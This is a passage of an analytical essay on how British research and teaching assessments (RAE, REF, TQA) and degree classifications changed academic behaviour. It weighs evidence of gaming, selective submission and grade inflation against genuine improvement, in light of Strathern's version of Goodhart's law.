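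Participants in the inspections also disagreed about their effects. Berglund sides with Strathern, but she had read the essay before she wrote, and she had already given up her job. John Sutherland wrote in the London Review of Books that the same inspections had "a bracing effect". He was thinking of colleagues who had done too little for years, while Berglund was describing her own exhaustion, so both could be right about the people they had in mind.

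## Does the later record of British ratings support her?

Strathern claims that ratings change how people work, and that a rating becomes less useful for distinguishing good from bad once people aim at it. There is strong evidence that conduct changed. Her second claim fits the evidence less well, because several ratings became better at separating departments even as more departments received top grades.

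### How researchers responded

Ian McNay, who ran a centre for higher education management at Anglia Polytechnic University, studied the effects of the 1992 RAE for HEFCE. He held focus groups, searched policy documents and surveyed about 400 researchers and 150 heads of department in 15 institutions. According to Times Higher Education, he said the exercise had "disempowered" 60 per cent of researchers, who felt they had lost control over their own work. Four-fifths of the heads thought their staff were doing better work than five years earlier, and two-thirds of staff thought the same of their own work. Yet only a third of researchers believed the RAE had improved research in general. These opinions are compatible, since people's work may have improved for reasons other than the RAE, but they may also have judged themselves more kindly than everyone else.

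In *Imbalancing the academy*, written nearly twenty years later, McNay adds that 62 per cent of the heads had seen harm to teaching. According to Times Higher Education, he had also found evidence that institutions moved money from teaching to research, especially small colleges hoping for their first research grades, and that some bullied excellent teachers who published little into resigning. All this rests on what people told him, and he had no ungraded universities for comparison. HEFCE paid for the study, which makes the unflattering answers a little easier to believe.

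Almost twenty years of publication records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, show that UK scientists changed how they published as the rules changed. They published substantially more articles for the 1992 round, when HEFCE collected publication totals. HEFCE stopped collecting totals for the 1996 round, and scientists gradually placed more papers in journals with high citation rates. Between 1997 and 2000 they co-authored more papers with each other, which raised the number of staff who counted as active researchers, but their joint output per head did not rise.

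Suppose one chemist writes six papers in the assessment period and her colleague writes two. The RAE allows each researcher to list up to four works, so only she has a full entry. If both sign all eight papers, each can list four different ones, and the department has two full entries without any extra research.

The change of direction is the strongest evidence that the criteria influenced scientists. A general shortage of money or rise in ambition might have made them publish more, but it would not explain why they turned from quantity towards better-known journals just when the criteria did. The 1996 shift was also roughly what HEFCE wanted. Researchers changed their conduct in both rounds, but the change was plainly a nuisance only in the first. McNay describes journal editors swamped with irrelevant articles, and "salami slicing", in which researchers split one set of findings into several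 thin papers.

John Fletcher, a professor of European literature, said in Times Higher Education's *Assessment reassessed* (1997) that he was turning down all requests for translations, bibliographies, review articles and entries in reference books, even from colleagues abroad, because he had concluded that panels gave them little credit. Reference books lost a contributor, although nobody had ordered him to stop and he may have misread the panels.

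### Better research, fewer researchers or easier marks?

The share of researchers in departments rated 5 or 5* rose from 23 per cent in 1992 to 31 per cent in 1996 and 55 per cent in 2001, according to Times Higher Education. In 1996 panels gave 24 per cent of submissions a 1 or a 2, but in 2001 only 6 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *Win-win situation helps UK research stay on top*. Physics World's *UK research hits new heights* (2001) reported that 29 of the 49 physics departments went up, 20 stayed level and none went down, although seven fewer departments had entered.

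Universities had become choosier about whom they entered. Goddard (2001), in *Selectivity raises scores across the board*, counts 46,700 full-time-equivalent researchers in 2001, down from more than 48,000 in 1996. Even a fall of about 3 per cent could matter because the grades had thresholds. For a 5, "virtually all" of the work below international level had to reach the national standard. McNay says this meant 95 per cent, which departments learned only after the results.

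A department of 40 might have 10 people doing international work, 28 at the national standard and 2 below it. Of the 30 below international level, 93 per cent are at the national standard, so the department misses a 5 and gets a 4. If it leaves out one of the two weakest, the figure rises to 28 out of 29, or 97 per cent, and the department gets a 5. The 39 people it submitted now count as working in a top-rated department, though none of them has done any new work.

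Ken Stout, an engineer at Birmingham, tried to measure how leaving staff out affected the 1996 league table by recalculating it as if universities had entered all their academic staff. He told Times Higher Education that Cranfield fell from 17th to 58th and Aberdeen rose from 55th to 37th. A Commons committee singled out a department that won a 5* in 2001 after entering fewer than 60 per cent of its staff, according to Times Higher Education's *MPs' report calls RAE 'damaging distraction'* (2002).

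There are also signs of real improvement. Overseas assessors agreed with the panels in 97 per cent of cases in 2001. That answers the charge that British panels were flattering British departments, but the assessors had not judged the 1996 submissions, so they could not say whether the standard had changed. Goddard also reports work by Jonathan Adams, a consultant to HEFCE, who found that citations to British papers had risen from 1.2 to 1.38 times the world average since 1996. Adams saw "nothing that suggests that this is not a genuine improvement" and thought selective funding had helped. But scientists had been steering their work towards much-cited journals partly because of the RAE, so citations were no longer a fully independent check on it.

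The best attempt to distinguish between the explanations concerns the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which replaced the RAE in 2014. Panels graded each piece of work from 1* to 4* ("world-leading"). In medicine and the life sciences, the share at 4* rose from 11.8 per cent in the last RAE, in 2008, to 23.9 per cent in 2014. *UK Doubles Its “World-Leading” Research in Life Sciences and Medicine* (Wooding, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015) uses a citation database to compare each of more than 100,000 submitted articles with others from the same field and year.

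The share of submitted articles in the most-cited tenth of world research had risen by nearly 25 per cent. Part of this rise came from selection, because universities submitted fewer articles in 2014. But the number of articles in the top tenth also rose by 10 per cent, and leaving out weak papers cannot raise that number. So some of the improvement was real, but improvement and selection together produced much less than a doubling. If the 4* share had grown by 25 per cent, it would have reached a little under 15 per cent.

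Wooding and colleagues conclude that the panels had most likely lowered their standards. In 2008 the panels gave a 4* to as many articles as fell in the top 4.4 per cent of world research by citations, and in 2014 to as many as fell in the top 7.3 per cent. Between the two rounds the funding councils had stopped paying for 2* work, and the panels knew it. A panel that wanted to protect its subject's funding therefore had a reason to grade generously, though nobody has shown that any panel reasoned this way, and the councils did not release grades for individual papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the difference between the two rounds is very large for an error of that kind.

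A change in what the REF counted raised the headline figures further. In 2014 panels also graded the research environment and the effects of research outside universities, called "impact". McNay points out that the 4* share for publications across all subjects rose from 14 to 22 per cent. The overall 4* share rose more, from 17 to 30 per cent, which McNay puts down to panels marking the other two elements more generously. Some universities had hired specialist writers to improve their accounts of impact.

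### Teaching scores

The average TQA score rose from 20.06 out of 24 in 1995–96 to 20.44 in 1996–98 and 21.70 in 1998–2000, then fell to 21.12 in the final round. Roger Cook of Napier University compiled these results for *Good teachers or great stage managers?* (Baty 2002). The share of departments scoring 22 or more, which the press called excellent, rose from a quarter to over half.

Departments could not opt out of the TQA, but they could influence which staff the assessors saw. Geoffrey Alderman, a former assessor who ran courses on raising TQA scores, said he advised departments to keep their weakest lecturers out of sight during a visit and hire better ones for the occasion. He also taught them never to declare an aim they could not show they had met. Peter Williams, head of the Quality Assurance Agency, conceded that there might be some truth in the charge that the exercise was "as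 much about theatre as quality", but he thought few honest teachers would deny that the prospect of a visit had made them think hard about their work. Even Alderman granted, in *Worthy project or just a game?* (Baty, 2001), that the visits had taken "dud teachers off the job" and helped universities find money for libraries.

There is one good piece of evidence that the marking itself grew easier. Meryl Aldridge, who was on one of the first teams to use the new marks in May 1995, recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that HEFCE then regarded 24 as perfection, which by definition nobody could achieve. A few years later, three of the four veterinary departments scored 24. Their teaching may well have been excellent, but the standard must have changed for them to get a mark that had been impossible by definition.

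Cook, Butcher and Raeside (2006), in *Recounting the scores*, found marked grade inflation and large differences between subjects, and noted that nobody had ever moderated the marks. Newspapers combined the scores in league tables. Assessors took different subjects in different years, so a university could gain or lose places depending on which of its departments they visited late. When Cook and colleagues adjusted for this, the scores changed significantly.

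### First-class degrees

The causes are even harder to separate in degree results, because universities set and mark their own examinations. The think tank Reform put the share of firsts at 7 per cent in 1997, 13 per cent in 2009 and 26 per cent in about 2017. Jim Dickinson, who quoted these figures in 2018, thought Reform too quick to blame falling standards. Students paying high fees may work harder, teaching and assessment may have improved, and more students may be retaking papers. He also noted that league tables had for years given universities points for "good honours", so the degree class had become a target for the university as well as the student. By 2024–25 nearly 30 per cent of graduates got a first, according to AcademicJobs' *The Unprecedented Rise in Top Grades Across UK Higher Education*, which cites official statistics.

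Firsts are an indirect test of Strathern's own example, the 2.1. If every extra first goes to a student who would once have had a 2.1, the share of students with at least a 2.1 does not change.

### Did the top grades stop separating good from bad?

The calculation used earlier for the 2.1, of how often a line separates two cases picked at random, gives a surprising answer here.

| Line | Share above it | Chance of separating two cases |
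|---|---|---|
| RAE 5 or 5*, all researchers, 1992 to 2001 | 23% to 55% | 35% to 50% |
| RAE 5 or 5*, physicists, 1996 to 2001 | 54% to 78% | 50% to 34% |
| TQA score of 22 or more, 1995–96 to 1998–2000 | 25% to 60.5% | 38% to 48% |
| 4*, life sciences and medicine, 2008 to 2014 | 11.8% to 23.9% | 21% to 36% |
| First-class degree, 1997 to 2024–25 | 7% to about 30% | 13% to 42% |

Only the physics ratings became less informative. A top grade that very few people get gives little information about everyone else, so it becomes more informative as more people get it, until about half have it. Strathern's reasoning about the 2.1 applies after that point. Physics had passed it by 2001, and so had philosophy in the TQA, where the average department scored 23.31 out of 24.

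A pass in the numerical TQA was almost useless to students from the start, because assessors failed only 15 of 1,916 departments over the whole exercise.

A cutoff can also separate departments on the wrong grounds. Old universities did much better than new ones in the TQA, and in 2000–01, 93 per cent of their departments got full marks for learning resources, against 63 per cent in colleges. Yet the agency reminded assessors in its guidebook that good teaching can happen in poor conditions. Either the richer universities taught better, or their scores partly reflected resources such as libraries.

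Ratings clearly did become harder to compare over time. A 4* was easier to get in 2014 than in 2008, and a 24 in 1999 did not mean the same as a 24 in 1995. The crowding at the top also disrupted funding. Paying for the 2001 grades at the old rates would have cost an extra £206 million, of which the government provided £30 million, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Research Assessment Exercise* (2004). HEFCE directed its limited budget to the highest-rated departments, and for 2008 the funding councils replaced the seven grades with a profile of each department's work. Officials can make a crowded scale useful again by adding a grade at the top, and McNay reports that after 2014 HEFCE even considered a 5* for research better than "world-leading".

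### The case for outside judges

The economist John Kay, in *Shame and kudos are the spur* (1998), defended the ratings against his Oxford colleagues. He had heard the same complaints from monopoly utilities, schools, doctors and pension sellers, who all said they were too busy and too good to need inspecting. He accepted that the RAE was bureaucratic and favoured what people could count. But he argued that universities now competed for star researchers and reviewed weak researchers more rigorously, and that school league tables had made schools try harder although no penalty followed. He thought shame and praise were enough, though it was better if money followed too.

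Kay knew Goodhart's law and gave his own example. If officials count the patients who have waited more than a year, many people will wait eleven months. Kay did not add that a patient who waits eleven months instead of fourteen has still gained three months, even if the hospital cared only about the target. A target can make the waiting list a worse measure and still shorten the wait, and the famous sentence gives no basis for deciding which matters more.

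His evidence is weaker than his argument. When one university hires a leading researcher away from another, the country has no more research than before. But the Commons committee, which criticised the RAE in other respects, concluded that it had raised research standards.

McNay reached a similar position in 1997. *RAE needs changing, but not replacing*, his article in Times Higher Education, discussed the leverage the RAE gave managers. Some older universities wanted to move the research money tied to the RAE to the research councils, which pay for particular projects. McNay feared that fewer universities would then get any, and that the councils would leave less room for researchers to follow their own curiosity. For all its faults, the RAE had rewarded newcomers. In a later round, historians at Oxford Brookes, a former polytechnic, outscored those at Oxford, a result no one would have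 predicted from reputation alone.

The TQA is harder to defend in this way. Kuenssberg's Glasgow doctoral thesis, *The origins, operation and impacts of quality assurance in UK higher education* (2015), drew on official documents, the published debate and ten interviews with key participants. She concluded that worries about quality had been justified and that a larger, more varied system needed some regulation. She found that courses became better organised, staff got more training and applicants got more information. But she found little evidence that teaching itself improved, and thought universities could have used the time better.

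Baty puts the cost of the whole exercise at £300 million, or about £20 million for each failing department. The per-department figure is a little unfair, since fear of failing may have kept other departments up to standard. But ten interviews can't show how often that happened, and Kuenssberg doesn't claim they can.

### "Audit culture" and an Irish objection

The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright turned the critique of university inspection into a theory of modern government. They use the term "audit culture" for a condition in which auditing has become a central organising principle of society. Their *Audit Culture Revisited* (2015) traces it from the grading of cadets at West Point in 1817 to the Ford Motor Company, the Vietnam War and customer ratings of airport toilets. They argue that audit culture makes people see themselves as calculating, self-managing individuals and strips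 professionals of autonomy.

Maguire, writing from Dublin, had already replied to an early version of Shore and Wright's argument in *Audit culture and anthropology* (2001). He agreed that universities were changing in worrying ways, but thought Shore and Wright relied too heavily on Michel Foucault, whose account of discipline described the schools, armies and prisons of an earlier age. He also suspected that "audit culture" was becoming an "imaginative bogeyman", replacing proper, perhaps comparative, research into society.

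Shore and Wright answered that they had moved beyond Foucault, and that academics could still regain control because they did so much of the auditing themselves. They called this "regulatory capture" and recommended it. Kay had warned that dons would learn to capture their assessors.

Their reply also misstated two figures. They wrote that the TQA cost £100 million a year "to find the 0.1 per cent of inspections that are failed". The newspaper analysis they cited gave roughly that sum as the total since 1995, and the 0.1 per cent referred to single marks. In 1998–2000, 0.6 per cent of inspections were failed.

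Maguire's bogeyman objection has grown stronger since. The 2015 article includes a General Motors engineer who worked out that paying for deaths in burning cars would cost less than a safer fuel tank. The calculation is horrifying, but nobody was auditing anyone. A concept broad enough to cover both this case and the RAE explains neither very well. Maguire also mentioned that Ireland had softened its own inspections after seeing the trouble in Britain. Comparing the two university systems, one inspected more harshly than the other, would have been a good test of Strathern's claims, but neither side did so.

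### Gaming under the REF

Researchers still describe the effects much as those in McNay's study did. *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* (2022) reports that researchers thought the REF's largest effect was to increase game playing, and that a group surveyed in both 2018 and 2020 held to that view. Respondents also thought the REF made research less novel and less true to researchers' own interests. The most common answer about research quality was that the REF had no influence, which counts against both its defenders and those who think it has ruined British scholarship.

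Changes in the rules have blocked some ways of gaming the ratings but made others possible. An official review in 2016 supported including all eligible staff, which would stop departments from leaving out their weaker researchers. But eligibility depends on a person's contract, and McNay reports that universities moved some academics to teaching-only contracts before the 2014 exercise, so they no longer counted.

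In June 2026 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, published *When university metrics backfire*, an article by Shahenda Shehata on the gaming of university metrics, based on her doctoral research. She interviewed 52 people across 18 UK business schools and studied documents and social media. Academics told her about choosing topics to suit particular journals, managing their lists of publications and bargaining over promotion criteria. Managers worked on the indicators for teaching and student satisfaction. People did these things partly out of ambition and partly to protect themselves.

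Interviews can't show how common this gaming is, and business schools may be an extreme case. Shehata would keep the ratings, but have universities use them to raise questions and leave the judgment to people who know the work.
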